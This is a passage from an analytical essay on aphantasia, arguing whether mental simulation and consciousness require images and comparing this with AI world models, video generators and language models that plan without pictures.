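A more radical view is that simulation needs nothing image-like. *Illusions of Imagery and Magical Experiences* describes a long debate among researchers over whether the representations behind mental simulation are pictorial or propositional. In a pictorial representation, distances correspond to distances in the scene, so a ball halfway between the table and the wall appears halfway between them. A propositional representation states facts, as a sentence or an equation does. Zenon Pylyshyn, the main defender of the propositional side, held that the experience of seeing a mental picture does not explain how people solve problems.

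Aphantasia supports him less clearly than it might seem to. *Artificial Phantasia* (2025), a paper about language models, argues that purely propositional imagery is more credible because people with aphantasia tend to report verbal strategies. But the participants with aphantasia in Reeder's experiment preferred strategies based on space or movement. Propositions also need not be in words, so a test that interferes with inner speech, like the one MX took, would miss a description in a nonverbal mental code.

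Descriptions can plausibly explain how people answer factual questions without images. *Dissociating voluntary mental imagery and mental simulation* mentions this possibility for tasks in which people judge whether something has a property, such as whether a lemon is yellow. Descriptions may also explain abstract thought. David Hume held that people think about triangles in general by having an image of a particular triangle and being ready to call up others. Research in Estonia's *Aphantasia challenges a centuries-old theory of abstract thought* (2026) reports that University of Tartu researchers argue that aphantasia poses a serious problem for this theory. A defender of Hume could answer that a schematic triangle is still an image. Either way, understanding what a triangle is does not require simulating an event.

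Mental rotation seems harder to explain with descriptions. *The development of dynamic perceptual simulations during sentence comprehension* says that propositional models could not readily explain why people take longer when a shape has to turn further. If the mind stored a list of facts about the shape, it could presumably rewrite them for any new angle in one step. Pylyshyn replied that people know real objects take longer to turn further, and may reproduce the extra time when they imagine the turn.

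A more direct reply is that a description can also change in small steps. The ball in the example above was only numbers, yet it passed through two intermediate positions before landing. Someone could rotate a shape without a picture by repeatedly adding five degrees to a stored angle, and this would take longer for larger rotations.

A system can also transform a representation without simulating anything. In Ullman's example, a computer stores an object as a table of coordinates and rotates it by rearranging the rows and columns. The first and last tables describe the object before and after it turns, but the tables in between don't correspond to any position along the way. For Ullman, a calculation counts as a simulation only if its intermediate steps represent states the world would pass through on the way to the outcome.

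Response times that rise with the angle of rotation are some evidence that people pass through intermediate positions, but little evidence of whether those positions are pictures or descriptions. The same is true of the electrical signal that MX produced when he rotated letters. Evidence that a remembered tilt is present in the visual cortex bears more directly on that question. Weber and colleagues found such evidence, but the people in their "weak" group had too much imagery for the findings to settle the question for aphantasia.

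### Do simulation and seeing share their details?

Luo, Gao and Deng (2025), in *Rethinking the Simulation vs. Rendering Dichotomy*, object to separating physics from graphics at all. They argue that people simulate events using the same finely detailed representations that underlie visual experience, and that people with aphantasia still have these representations without experiencing them.

First, they deny that the brain's two visual streams work separately. Parts of the dorsal stream combine information about the eyes, head and body, so that objects seem to stay in place when the eyes move. The dorsal stream therefore contributes to what people experience, as well as to action. Researchers have also decoded which object a subject is looking at from activity in parietal cortex, even when the subject did not have to report it.

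Luo and colleagues also draw on a theory of consciousness called perceptual reality monitoring, in which a system in the front of the brain determines whether a sensory signal comes from the world or from imagination or noise. If the system accepts the signal, it sends back a pointer to where the visual details are stored, and other areas decode these details into an experience. Luo and colleagues suggest that people with aphantasia have trouble only with the decoding, so the details would still be available for simulation even though the person would not see them. They point out that in Kutsche's twelve cases of imagery loss after brain damage, the lesions were connected to the left fusiform gyrus, and none significantly damaged the prefrontal cortex. They also note that robots often perform better with detailed visual representations.

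Luo and colleagues are right that the two streams interact, but this doesn't count much against Balaban and Ullman. A graphics engine has to use the positions that the physics engine calculates, or it would draw the ball in the wrong place. We should therefore expect simulation and visual experience to share information about layout. The dispute is over whether simulation also needs colour, texture and other details of appearance. Decoding an object's identity from parietal cortex while someone looks at it doesn't show that the person would need those details to predict its movement.

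The evidence from brain lesions doesn't settle the question either. The fusiform gyrus is part of the ventral stream, where Balaban and Ullman would expect damage to disrupt rendering. Luo and colleagues concede that decoding itself may not help with spatial reasoning, which brings them closer to the view they oppose. Both sides can say that people with aphantasia simulate normally but don't render.

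Farah's patient is harder for Luo and colleagues to explain. If he had lost only the experience of visual detail, he should still have been able to answer questions about colours and animals' tails. He often couldn't, yet his mental rotation was normal. He seems to have managed without much of the information about appearance that other people have. Luo and colleagues could respond that the drawings in a rotation task supply the necessary detail, but he also scanned a map from imagination. Bainbridge's drawing experiment is consistent with this, since people with aphantasia drew less colour but placed objects just as accurately.

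Visual detail can still be useful. The sheen of a ball may reveal that it is glass and will shatter. But the sheen matters when a person first works out what the ball is made of. After that, she can represent it as a fragile object and simulate the fall without the sheen.

A better test would record brain activity while people make a prediction. Participants could watch a ball roll behind a screen and predict where it will come out, while researchers try to decode its position, colour and texture from parietal cortex. Luo's view would gain support if researchers could decode colour and texture even when these were irrelevant to the prediction, and if disrupting the brain's representation of them made predictions worse. The scans that Scholz and colleagues cite against unconscious imagery cannot replace this test, because they concern the primary visual cortex and involved no prediction.

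### Four meanings of "imageless"

Simulating events without images may mean that the simulation has no picture-like content, and the evidence supports this reading best. People who report no visual images rotate shapes and count moves several steps ahead as accurately as others, and most objective tests detect no sign of the colours or brightness that other people imagine. Given the decoding results, they could still have pictures they are unaware of, but nobody has shown that people with aphantasia need such pictures for these tasks.

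A stronger claim is that the simulation has no sensory format at all. A computer that stores the ball as numbers shows that this is possible, but not that people do it. Someone who imagines turning a shape with her hand uses a sensory or motor format, even if it isn't visual. *An integration model of mental imagery and aphantasia* (Scholz et al., 2026) proposes that people with aphantasia have "sensory precursors", rudimentary sensory codes that fall short of imagery. If those codes help with rotation, the process uses sensory information even though it involves no image. People who report no imagery in any of the senses are the best ones to test, but their reports alone can't establish what format they use.

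"Imageless" can also mean that the person experiences nothing while simulating. Many people with aphantasia say they just know the answer, which supports the absence of *visual* experience. But they often rate their spatial imagery highly, and some describe a sense of position or movement. Phillips and Teng take this to be conscious imagery, while Luo and colleagues see no reason the spatial part must be conscious. Experiments that measure only accuracy cannot distinguish these views, so we don't yet know whether anyone simulates events with no accompanying experience.

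Finally, success on a task does not show that people with aphantasia simulate events, because they might solve it another way. MX apparently compared the angles of cube shapes by eye, and someone can judge from a tower's height alone that it will fall. Researchers also disagree about how much people with ordinary imagery simulate physical events. *Dynamic tracking of objects in the macaque dorsomedial frontal cortex* mentions experiments suggesting that people often rely on an efficient but inflexible rule that links what they see directly to a response.

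The rotation results are better evidence, because response times rise with the angle in people with aphantasia too, but they only concern objects that turn in place. To test simulation of events more directly, researchers could ask people with aphantasia where a ball will land after one, two or three bounces behind a screen. If they simulate its path, they should take longer with each added bounce, and their errors should grow as small uncertainties add up. Researchers could also use situations in which most people's intuitions go wrong in the same way, such as magicians' rope tricks. If people with aphantasia made the same mistakes as everyone else and slowed down in the same places, they would probably be simulating events in much the same way as people with imagery.

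## What does aphantasia imply for theories that tie consciousness to counterfactual simulation?

If people can work out what would happen without picturing it, anyone who ties consciousness to simulation has to say what the simulation consists of. The neuroscientist Karl Friston holds that consciousness requires a model of what one's actions would lead to. Ryota Kanai and his colleagues hold that the brain must also turn the contents of its model into sensory form. Anil Seth uses counterfactuals more narrowly, to explain why the things we see seem real. Neither Friston nor Kanai's group mentions aphantasia in setting out these views, so we can only infer what it implies for them.

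### Friston: modelling the consequences of action

In *Am I Self-Conscious?*, Friston (2018) starts from the claim that to stay alive, a creature must keep returning to a small range of conditions, such as a normal body temperature, and avoid conditions that are improbable for its kind. He describes this as inference about the causes of what the creature senses. By this broad definition, even a virus makes inferences, but he doesn't think it is conscious.

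In Friston's view, the virus lacks a model of what its own actions would bring about. Consequences come after actions, so such a model has to extend into the future, as well as cover some of the past. Friston calls this temporal thickness. Possible outcomes multiply as the model extends further ahead, which gives it counterfactual depth. With three possible actions at each step, there are 9 sequences of two actions and 243 sequences of five. Friston contrasts viruses with vegans, who can compare several futures and choose one. Natural selection also selects among alternatives, but these are separate organisms, whereas a conscious creature compares alternatives within itself.

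Friston works within active inference, a mathematical framework that treats both perception and action as inference. On this approach, a creature favours the course of action, or policy, with the lowest expected free energy. His essay describes this quantity in words, and Whyte, Corcoran and colleagues (2024), in *On the Minimal Theory of Consciousness Implicit in Active Inference*, a group that includes both Friston and Seth, give the equation. For a single step ahead, it amounts to:

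G(π) = Σₒ q(o | π) ln [q(o | π) / p(o | C)] + Σₛ q(s | π) H[p(o | s)] − N(π)

G(π) is the expected free energy of a policy π, o is a possible observation, and s is a possible hidden state of the world. Σ means summing over all possible observations or states, and ln is the natural logarithm. The terms q(o | π) and q(s | π) are the creature's predicted probabilities for each observation and each state if it follows the policy. C stands for its preferences, which also take the form of probabilities, so p(o | C) is high for observations it wants.

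The first sum, called risk, measures how far the predicted observations differ from the preferred ones. In the second, called ambiguity, H[p(o | s)] is the uncertainty about the observation that would remain even if the creature knew the state. N(π) is novelty, or how much the creature expects to learn about which observations go with which states. The value of a longer plan is the sum of the values for each step.

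Suppose the woman with a glass near the edge of her table prefers finding it whole to finding it broken, by 99% to 1%. She thinks it has an 80% chance of surviving the evening where it is and 98% if she moves it. The risk of leaving it is 0.8 × ln(0.8/0.99) + 0.2 × ln(0.2/0.01), or about 0.43. The risk of moving it is about 0.004. She can easily tell a whole glass from a broken one and has nothing to learn about glasses, so the other two terms are zero and she should move it. If the room were so dark that she could only guess whether the glass was whole, the ambiguity would be ln 2, or about 0.69, and turning on the light would remove it.

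None of this requires a picture, because "whole" and "broken" are two items on a list, each with a probability. A single picture could show the glass whole or broken, but not an 80% chance of one and a 20% chance of the other. In the layered models that Whyte and colleagues describe, an "observation" can also be what a lower level has inferred about the world. The level that compares plans could therefore use the category "broken" without representing where each piece of glass lies.

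Corcoran, Pezzulo and Hohwy (2020), in *From allostatic agents to counterfactual cognisers*, make a similar point with three imaginary creatures modelled loosely on bacteria. The simplest swims straight ahead while food is increasing and turns in a random direction when it isn't. The second also tracks the time of day, so it can slow down before the cold of night arrives. Only the third, the most complex, can compare what it would sense after a turn if the world were sunny with what it would sense if it were shady, which matters if sunlight dries up its food. This creature simulates food levels, but there is no reason to suppose that it forms a mental picture of its surroundings.

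Corcoran and colleagues treat this kind of counterfactual inference as the mark of cognition, not of consciousness. Someone could accept their argument, agree that people with aphantasia think ahead, and still ask what makes that thinking conscious.

### Does aphantasia reduce counterfactual depth?

Aphantasia would count against Friston's theory if people with it were conscious but could not represent the consequences of their actions. Their performance on the stockings task suggests that they can.

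*A cognitive profile of multi-sensory imagery, memory and dreaming in aphantasia* suggests that visual imagery may be an essential format for simulating past and future events. If so, people without it might have less counterfactual depth. But its survey measured how richly people said they imagined the future, not how many alternatives they consider.

A real planning deficit in aphantasia would raise the question of whether Friston's theory implies that people with aphantasia are less conscious. He suggests that the thickness of our models, meaning how far ahead they represent the consequences of our actions, rises and falls with waking and sleeping, and that we lose consciousness when they become as thin as a virus's. If more thickness always meant more consciousness, a chess player who looks ten moves ahead would be more conscious than one who looks two moves ahead. It seems more sensible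 to say that our models need only reach a certain thickness for us to be fully conscious. People who planned somewhat less well would still meet that requirement, as long as they could represent some consequences of their actions.

Whyte and colleagues propose that a particular thought or perception is conscious in humans if it involves a belief about the world that is precise enough, and changes slowly enough, to inform a choice between alternative actions. The belief doesn't have to actually inform a choice. This fits what people with aphantasia describe as "just knowing". Their belief that spinach is darker than lettuce can guide what they say or which leaf they pick, so on this account it can be conscious without a mental image.

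Unconscious images would be harder for this version of active inference to explain. If people with aphantasia used images they were unaware of to decide whether two shapes matched, those images would inform a choice and so, by Whyte and colleagues' criterion, should be conscious. A defender could answer that the images remain at a lower level of the model and only the verdict, "same" or "different", reaches the level where the person chooses. Even so, the theory fits better with the view that people with aphantasia have no such images.

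### Kanai: generating sensory representations

Kanai, Chang and colleagues (2019), in *Information generation as a functional basis of consciousness*, propose that consciousness enables behaviour that is more than a reflex, such as responding to something that is no longer there. In one kind of experiment, people hear a tone and, after a gap, feel a puff of air in the eye. They learn to blink at the tone only if they become aware that the two go together. If the tone is still sounding when the puff arrives, they can learn without this awareness.

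Another example is the patient DF, whose brain damage left her unable to report the tilt of a slot. She could still post a letter through it, turning the letter to the right angle as she reached. But when the experimenters turned off the light and made her wait a few seconds, she failed. A 2014 paper by Hesse and Schenk gives reason to doubt this result, as Kanai and colleagues acknowledge. They also list planning, since someone on a couch can think about making coffee in the kitchen without getting up.

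They argue that all these activities require the brain to generate sensory representations that do not simply reflect its current input. They explain this with the variational autoencoder, an artificial neural network with two halves. An encoder compresses a picture, such as a photograph of a face, into a short list of numbers, and a decoder expands the list into a picture again. After training, the decoder alone can also turn a new list of numbers into a picture of a face that belongs to no real person.

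Kanai and colleagues link consciousness to what the decoder does and reject the idea that compression produces it. They suggest that the brain's equivalent of the decoder is the predictions that higher areas send back towards the senses.

Kanai and colleagues propose two versions of their hypothesis. The weak version holds that people must generate such representations to do tasks that depend on consciousness, so success on those tasks is a sign of consciousness. The strong version holds that generating them is sufficient for consciousness, so a fairly simple machine that generated them would be conscious, possibly even an autoencoder. Kanai and colleagues expect many readers to find this unlikely but want to leave the possibility open.

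Aphantasia is a stronger challenge to this theory than to Friston's. People with aphantasia can remember a tilt over a delay and plan several moves ahead. According to the theory, delayed and planned responses like these require generated sensory representations, yet people with aphantasia report no image while making them.

A comparison with DF suggests what may have gone wrong. She was not aware of the tilt when it was in front of her, and she could not use it after a delay. People with aphantasia see the tilt normally and can still use it after a delay, although they report no image of it. Perhaps a delayed response requires someone to have been aware of the thing at the time and to have stored something about it, but not to experience it again during the delay. The blinking experiments are compatible with this, because they show that people have to notice the connection between the tone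 and the puff, not that they have to hear the tone in their heads during the gap.

The usefulness of simulation for planning also does not explain why anything should be decoded into sensory form. Kanai and colleagues give the example of using an internal bird's-eye model to find the best path through a maze. A model that contains only the junctions and the passages between them is enough for that, because a planner can step through it from junction to junction without producing a sensory image of any of them.

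### Could perception, spatial imagery or hidden images save the theory?

Kanai and colleagues hold that the brain's generative models also produce ordinary perception. When someone looks at a face, the same networks that could imagine a face generate a representation of the one in view, and signals from the eyes fill in the details. People with aphantasia would therefore generate sensory representations all day. This explains how they can be conscious under the theory, but not how they remember the tilt of something they can no longer see.

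Aphantasia also raises the question of why the same process should fail during imagining but work during seeing. In *Mental Imagery*, Cavedon-Taylor objects that if imagery were a kind of perception, disorders of imagery would count as disorders of perception. Aphantasia seems a good example of the problem, since people with aphantasia generally see well. In *Predictive Processing and Perception*, Cavedon-Taylor makes a related case against the view that perceiving and imagining are the same process in the brain.

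Silvanto (2025), in *Interoception, insula, and agency*, offers an explanation that Kanai and colleagues could adopt. He proposes that in aphantasia, the frontal cortex sends predictions to the visual areas that are too weak to produce an image. Input from the eyes stabilises the process and corrects weak predictions during seeing, but nothing compensates for them during imagining. Silvanto traces the weakness to the insula, a region that tracks the state of the body, but he says that direct evidence linking bodily signals to imagery in aphantasia is limited.

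Some evidence suggests that in people with aphantasia, less information reaches the visual cortex from elsewhere in the brain. Silvanto describes an experiment by Montabes de la Cruz and colleagues in which people with aphantasia listened to sounds in a scanner. Classifiers could still identify the sounds from activity in auditory areas, but did less well with activity in early visual cortex. This helps to explain the missing imagery. Kanai and colleagues hold that signals travelling back within the visual system produce visual experience, so it would be a problem for their theory if these signals were equally weak during ordinary seeing. The experiment tested the influence of hearing on vision and doesn't show whether they are.

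If Silvanto is right, people with aphantasia should have more trouble seeing than other people when their eyes provide little information, such as in fog or when a picture is mostly hidden. Researchers could test this by gradually degrading pictures and comparing how much detail people with and without aphantasia need to recognize them. If both groups needed the same amount, it would be harder to argue that seeing and imagining depend on the same predictions.

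The theory might also survive if people with aphantasia generate another kind of sensory content. Kanai and colleagues do not restrict their hypothesis to vision, and one of their examples is predicting how waving a hand would feel. Phillips holds that the evidence shows only a lack of visual-object imagery. Someone who remembers a tilt as the direction a finger would point is arguably generating something sensory.

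Whether spatial imagery counts as sensory depends on what it consists of, and Luo and colleagues complain that its defenders have not made this clear. If it belongs to no particular sense, it is hard to call it a sensory representation, and the theory can no longer use it as an example. Imagery of movement would be a better example, but people with aphantasia may not routinely generate that either. *Dissociating voluntary mental imagery and mental simulation* mentions an experiment in which people with aphantasia read sentences about hand actions, such as pulling a hair from one's arm, and did not show the muscle response that researchers take as a sign of simulating the movement. This is only suggestive, because reading about an action is not the same as planning one. People who report no imagery in any sense would provide a stronger test.

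Finally, people with aphantasia might generate visual images without being aware of them. That would be consistent with the claim that delayed responses require generated representations, but not with the strong version of the theory, on which generating a representation is enough for consciousness, unless the person is wrong about having no conscious image. Kanai and colleagues would have to say either that the person consciously experiences an image and wrongly denies it, or that a generated representation needs something more to become conscious.

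*A Systematic Review of Aphantasia* describes a proposal by Arcangeli that raises the same difficulty. She distinguishes mental imagery, a kind of content such as the appearance of an apple, from sensory imagination, which re-creates the experience of perceiving. Many people with aphantasia might have the content and lack only the re-creation. Kanai and colleagues would then need to explain why content generated by the brain does not produce an experience. Blomkvist is right that we still don't know whether people with aphantasia have unconscious images, so this objection to the strong version holds only if they do.

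### Is a vivid image a detailed one?

Kanai and colleagues propose that an experience is more vivid when the generative model produces more detail. On their account, seeing a face is more vivid than imagining one because the eyes supply details that imagination leaves out. They suggest that dreams can be more vivid than waking images because no input from the eyes interrupts them.

Zhang and colleagues think the difference in vividness between perception and imagery helps people distinguish what is happening from what they are only imagining. They note that research on reality monitoring offers some support for this, since people can mistake a sufficiently vivid image for something they have seen.

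The sparse drawings that people with aphantasia made from memory partly fit the proposal. But they drew the objects in the right places, and accurate positions are also details. Weber found that the visual cortex holds a remembered tilt equally well in people with weak and strong imagery, which likewise suggests that precision about one feature is not enough to make an image vivid.

Kanai and colleagues could answer that vividness depends on the total amount of detail, or on colour and brightness in particular. If the total matters, adding many precisely remembered locations should make an image more vivid even without colour, but this should make little difference if vividness depends on colour and brightness. Until they specify what counts as detail, aphantasia can't provide a clear test of the claim.

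### Seth: why a tomato looks solid

Seth (2015), in *The Cybernetic Bayesian Brain*, discusses what he calls perceptual presence, the sense that the things we perceive are real. When we look at a tomato, we see only its front, but we seem to be aware that it has a back. A picture of a tomato does not give the same impression. Seth explains the difference by what the brain predicts would happen if we moved. Walking around a real tomato would reveal its other side, and picking it up would change its appearance in familiar ways. A model is counterfactually rich if it encodes many such links between possible actions and their sensory effects.

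Seth applies this to synaesthesia, in which, for example, a black letter makes someone experience a colour. People with synaesthesia usually know that the colour is not part of the world. Seth suggests that this is because the brain has little to learn about how the colour would change with their movements, so its model of the colour is counterfactually poor.

A clear blue sky seems to be a counterexample. It looks real, though moving one's head hardly changes it. In a later exchange, Seth responds by separating the impression of a solid object from the impression that something is unreal. The sky doesn't look like an object, which fits the small number of predictions about it. But it doesn't look unreal either, because nothing violates those predictions. An afterimage does look unreal, because it moves with the eyes in a way that nothing in the world would.

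In that exchange, the philosopher Wanja Wiese doubts that counterfactual richness matters most. Wiese argues that presence may depend equally well on how closely the brain connects an object with other causes. For example, we might expect the tomato to move if the wind blew or to roll if someone tilted the table, whether or not we did anything ourselves. Seth accepts that such expectations can be relevant but regards predictions about our own actions as more fundamental.

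Aphantasia does not decide between the two theories, because it affects imagining and both theories explain perception. The predictions that Seth describes are also implicit, so nobody has to decide to picture the back of a tomato to see it as solid. If they did, solid objects should look more like photographs to people with aphantasia.

Researchers could check this by letting people walk around virtual objects, some of which have the wrong shape at the back. If people with aphantasia were as surprised by the wrong shapes as everyone else, they would seem to have the same implicit expectations. This would show that a person can have the predictions Seth describes without being able to form an image, but not that the predictions cause the sense of presence.

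Friston limits the word "counterfactual" to things that have not happened yet, and suggests that Seth may also apply it to competing explanations of what is happening now. When Seth discusses the tomato, though, he is describing the effects of actions a person could take, which is close to what Friston means. More importantly, Friston uses counterfactuals to explain what separates conscious creatures from viruses, whereas Seth uses them to explain why one experience seems more real than another.

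### What aphantasia can and cannot test

People with aphantasia are clearly conscious, since they see, feel pain and describe what they are thinking. Consciousness therefore does not require voluntary visual imagery. If the reports of people who also lack imagery in the other senses are accurate, it does not require voluntary imagery in those senses either. Neither group shows that consciousness is possible without simulation, because people with aphantasia still seem able to simulate events.

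To test Friston's central claim, researchers would need a different kind of case, someone who is conscious but has no model of what would follow from any action. Patients with damage to the hippocampus come closer, since they have trouble imagining new scenes. But a patient who can't describe what she might do next summer may still know that a glass will fall if she lets go. Friston doesn't say how thick a model must be to be conscious, so it is hard to say what would count as a counterexample.

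It also matters whether consciousness requires actual simulation or only the capacity for it. Someone absorbed in a sunset may not be comparing courses of action, yet she is conscious. Whyte and colleagues can accept this because they require only that her belief about the sunset could inform a choice. If Friston requires her to be running through alternatives at that moment, he has to suppose she does so without noticing. Aphantasia doesn't help settle this question, because the example applies equally to people with and without it.

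The distinction between losing an image and losing consciousness matters in practice because, as Friston notes, studies of minimally conscious patients often rely on asking them to imagine an activity, such as playing tennis. A patient with aphantasia might understand the request and try to comply without producing the brain activity the researchers are looking for. Tennis mainly calls for imagery of movement, which many people with aphantasia have, so the risk is probably greatest for those who lack imagery in every sense. Doctors could ask relatives whether the patient ever mentioned being unable to imagine things, and could include a task that requires no imagery, such as silently counting.

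## Should image-like rollouts count when judging an AI system's counterfactual depth?

Some AI systems predict the outcome of an action by generating video of it, while others predict it as a list of numbers without ever turning it into a picture. If counterfactual depth matters for consciousness, as Friston holds, anyone comparing these systems has to decide whether the pictures give a system more counterfactual depth. Aphantasia is relevant because people who report no mental images can still plan several moves ahead.

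### Four designs

Current systems differ in what they predict and in what they use pictures for, if they produce any. In the table below, a compressed state is a list of numbers that summarises a scene.

| Design | Examples | What the system predicts | What the pictures are for |
|---|---|---|---|
| Video world model | Genie 3, Veo 3.1, Wan 2.6 | Video frames | They are the product |
| Dreamer family | Dreamer 4 | Compressed states | Training, and letting people watch |
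| Planner without reconstruction | MuZero, V-JEPA 2 | Compressed states | There are none |
| Language model planning in text | Gemini 3, GPT-5.1 | Sentences | There are none, unless the model also generates images |

When a user presses a key to turn left, a controllable video model such as Google DeepMind's Genie 3 generates what they would then see. Veo 3.1 and Wan 2.6 generate video from a starting picture, following written instructions.

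Dreamer 4 learned to find diamonds in the video game Minecraft from recordings of people playing, without playing the game itself during training. The task takes more than 20,000 mouse and keyboard actions, according to Hafner, Yan and Lillicrap (2025), in *Training Agents Inside of Scalable World Models*. *Reinforcement Learning* (2024), an overview whose later versions cover Dreamer 4, describes its world model as a fairly standard video model with two parts:

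p(next compressed state | recent compressed states, action)

p(picture | compressed state)

These are the transition model and the observation model again. Dreamer 4 needs the observation model, its decoder, early in training, when it learns to compress and reconstruct video frames as an autoencoder does. Later, the agent practises inside the model. It proposes actions, the model predicts the compressed states that would follow, and another part of the network estimates the reward. This practice doesn't require decoding the states into images, though Hafner and colleagues decoded some of the rollouts so that people could see them.

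MuZero, which DeepMind introduced in 2019, did not reconstruct observations. It searched through possible moves in chess, Go and Atari games using hidden states trained only to predict rewards, promising moves and how well the game would turn out. A newer approach, the joint-embedding predictive architecture, trains a model to predict a compressed version of the next observation instead of the observation itself. *Vision-Predictor-Action* (2026) notes that such models don't have to use capacity on changes in lighting or background, and cites V-JEPA 2, which plans a robot's movements in this way.

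LeWorldModel, a small system of the same kind, shows how the planning works. In *LeWorldModel*, Maes, Le Lidec and colleagues (2026) had it push a T-shaped block into a target position in a simulated world. An encoder reduces each camera image to 192 numbers, and a predictor calculates the 192 numbers that would follow a given action. The system also encodes a picture of the goal, then samples 300 sequences of actions, predicts where each would lead, and keeps the 30 whose final numbers are closest to the goal's. It samples new sequences similar to these and repeats the process up to 30 times, so it may compare 9,000 rollouts before it moves. Each rollout is only five steps long because errors build up as predictions extend further ahead. The system succeeded 96% of the time. *Flow Policies as Actions of Skill-Level World Models* (2026) uses the same model to plan longer robot tasks and says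 of it that "Nothing is reconstructed".

Language models can plan by writing out what would follow from each option. The same network proposes the actions and predicts their results, as *Reinforcement Learning* points out, so there is no separate world model to inspect.

### Two robots, one decoder

There is no agreed way to measure counterfactual depth in a machine. The criteria and the example that follow are therefore an argument, not a report of existing research. Four questions seem relevant:

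- How many steps ahead does the system predict?
- How many alternative courses of action does it compare?
- Do its predictions change in the right way when its own actions change?
- Do the predictions affect what it chooses?

Suppose two household robots have to wipe a table with a glass near the edge. They use the same transition model and planner. At each of two steps, a robot can wipe, move the glass to safety or wait. A clean table earns 10 points and a broken glass loses 100. Each wipe has a 20% chance of knocking the glass off unless the robot has moved it. The planner calculates the expected points for all nine sequences.

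| First action | Then wipe | Then move the glass | Then wait |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wipe | −26 | −10 | −10 |
| Move the glass | 10 | 0 | 0 |
| Wait | −10 | 0 | 0 |

Wiping twice, for example, leaves the glass whole 64% of the time (0.8 × 0.8), so the expected total is 10 − 36 = −26. Both robots move the glass and then wipe.

Only the first robot has a decoder, which can turn any predicted state into a picture of the glass on the table or in pieces on the floor. The planner never uses these pictures, so removing the decoder changes neither the numbers in the table nor the robot's choice. Both robots plan two steps ahead, compare nine sequences, predict different results for different actions and choose accordingly. Any measure based on the four questions must therefore give them the same score.

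Changing the transition model does change what the robots do. If the model predicted that moving the glass would break it half the time, moving it and then wiping would be worth −40, and both robots would do nothing.

The pictures would contribute to the robot's counterfactual depth if its planner used them. For example, a second network might assign each outcome a value by scoring how tidy the room is in the decoded picture. The robot could then no longer compare its options without the decoder, so its choices would depend on the pictures.

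Removing a decoder after training is also different from training without one. Dreamer 4 learned its compressed states by reconstructing video, so it would have been a different agent if it had never had a decoder. When Maes and colleagues added a decoder to LeWorldModel and trained it to reconstruct images as well, its success rate on a single task fell from 96% to 86%, though the result with reconstruction was fairly variable (a standard deviation of 7.5 points). They suggest that reconstruction made the model encode visual details that don't matter for control.

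They also trained a decoder separately, only to find out what the 192 numbers contained. It recovered the general layout of a scene but lost details such as the exact angle of the robot's gripper. As with brain scans of people with aphantasia, the fact that a decoder can recover a picture does not mean that the system ever forms one.

### Vivid video without a choice

Suppose we give a video generator a photograph of the same table and ask it to show someone wiping it. The video may show the glass wobble, fall and shatter, with light catching the pieces, in far more detail than anything the robots' planner produces. But the generator is not deciding whether to wipe the table, and it compares no alternatives. Genie 3 comes closer because its predictions depend on actions, but the user chooses those actions. If an agent ran Genie 3 several times with different actions and chose the best result,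 the combined system would have some counterfactual depth. That depth would come from comparing outcomes, which LeWorldModel does without video. *Delta-JEPA* (2026) similarly argues that planning needs accurate predictions of how different actions change the future, not photorealistic ones.

Generating a video does not necessarily help an AI system solve a planning problem. In *MentisOculi*, Zeller, Wiedemer and colleagues (2026) tested video generators on a version of the puzzle Rush Hour, in which other vehicles have to move before a red car can leave a crowded car park. They worked out the moves from each video and ignored minor visual errors. Veo 3.1 and Wan 2.6 never did better than random moves. A Veo video cost $3.20, more than 60,000 times as much as a text answer from Gemini 2.5, which performed about as well. These video generators date from late 2025, and later ones may plan better.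 Even a perfect solution would show only that the video contained a good plan. To find out how many alternatives the generator had considered, researchers would have to examine how it produced the video.

The question about choice is harder to answer for agents like Dreamer. Maes and colleagues note that once such an agent is trained, it acts directly and no longer needs the world model. Rollouts during training shaped how it acts, but it doesn't run new ones when it chooses an action. On a strict reading of the fourth question, it has less counterfactual depth than LeWorldModel, which compares thousands of rollouts each time it plans. Dreamer 4 is a less clear case, because the part that chooses actions is built on the world model's network and might use some of what that network has learned about consequences without running a rollout.

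Language models need a different check, because a model can write out a plan and then base its decision on something else. Researchers could change one predicted consequence in the written plan and see whether the decision changes too.

### Language models on an imagery task

In *Artificial Phantasia*, McCarty and Morales gave language models a task that psychologists had thought people could do only by forming mental pictures. In one item, participants imagine a capital D, turn it 90 degrees to the left and attach a capital J to the bottom centre. The result looks like an umbrella. Twelve items came from a 1989 experiment by Ronald Finke, Steven Pinker and Martha Farah. McCarty and Morales wrote another 48 so that models could not have learned the answers from earlier publications.

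A hundred people each listened to 15 of the items and answered without drawing. Another 376 people and the researchers rated each answer from 1 to 5 for how well it described the finished figure.

| Who did the task | Average score |
|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 3.65 |
| GPT-5 | 3.35 |
| o3-Pro | 3.31 |
| o3 | 3.13 |
| People | 2.85 |
| o3, generating a picture at each step | 2.77 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 2.65 |
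| GPT-5 with minimal reasoning | 2.04 |

McCarty and Morales say that all four models at the top of the table beat people. The evidence is weaker for o3, whose result (p = 0.0067) misses the threshold of 0.0028 that they set to correct for multiple comparisons. Generating pictures lowered o3's score, while reasoning for longer in text raised GPT-5's considerably.

They conclude that the models solved the task by manipulating language, and that the task therefore does not require a pictorial format. They also mention that one participant who scored 16 on the VVIQ came fifth out of the hundred people. Across the group, VVIQ scores did not predict performance.

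The experiment shows that a system can do the task without producing a picture, but it is less informative about what happens inside the system. Companies don't publish the designs of the best models, and these models accept images as input, so they must have learned from some. McCarty and Morales therefore also consider that the models may reason in something like language while drawing on what they learned from pictures, or may form something like pictures internally. They think internal pictures are unlikely because image generators are bad at combining shapes. But that weakness could also explain why o3 did worse when it drew, since a wrong picture can mislead a system that would have managed without one. They also suggest that models may have learned spatial relationships from text, which would resemble Phillips's explanation of aphantasia.

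The comparison with people is also uneven, because a model that reasons at length in text can refer back to what it has written, while the human participants had to keep the whole figure in mind. They might have scored higher if they had been allowed to take notes.

### Do pictures help the models?

In most later experiments, generated pictures have not yet helped AI systems reason. In *Can image generation help visual reasoning?* (2026), a model wrote a hint, an image generator drew a picture from it, and the model then answered a visual question using the original images and the new one. Average accuracy across 13 pairings of model and generator was lower than when the models reasoned only in text.

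Bad drawings only partly explain the models' failures. When Zeller and colleagues gave models correct pictures of every step, accuracy improved on some puzzles, but on others the models still failed to use the pictures well. Yet Gemini 3 and GPT-5.1 solved Rush Hour about as well as people when they received each vehicle's position, size and direction as text, so they could evidently plan the moves from a description. The human comparison group was only five doctoral students, two of whom had helped to run the study.

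Models may get better at visualising with training. *Hyperphantasia* (2025) tested models on visual puzzles and found that they could not visualise consistently, but that training on moderately difficult examples began to help with harder and even new tasks. *Visual Generation Unlocks Human-Like Reasoning through Multimodal World Models* (2026) gives a more optimistic account of generated pictures, treating them as a way for a model to make its predictions about the world explicit.

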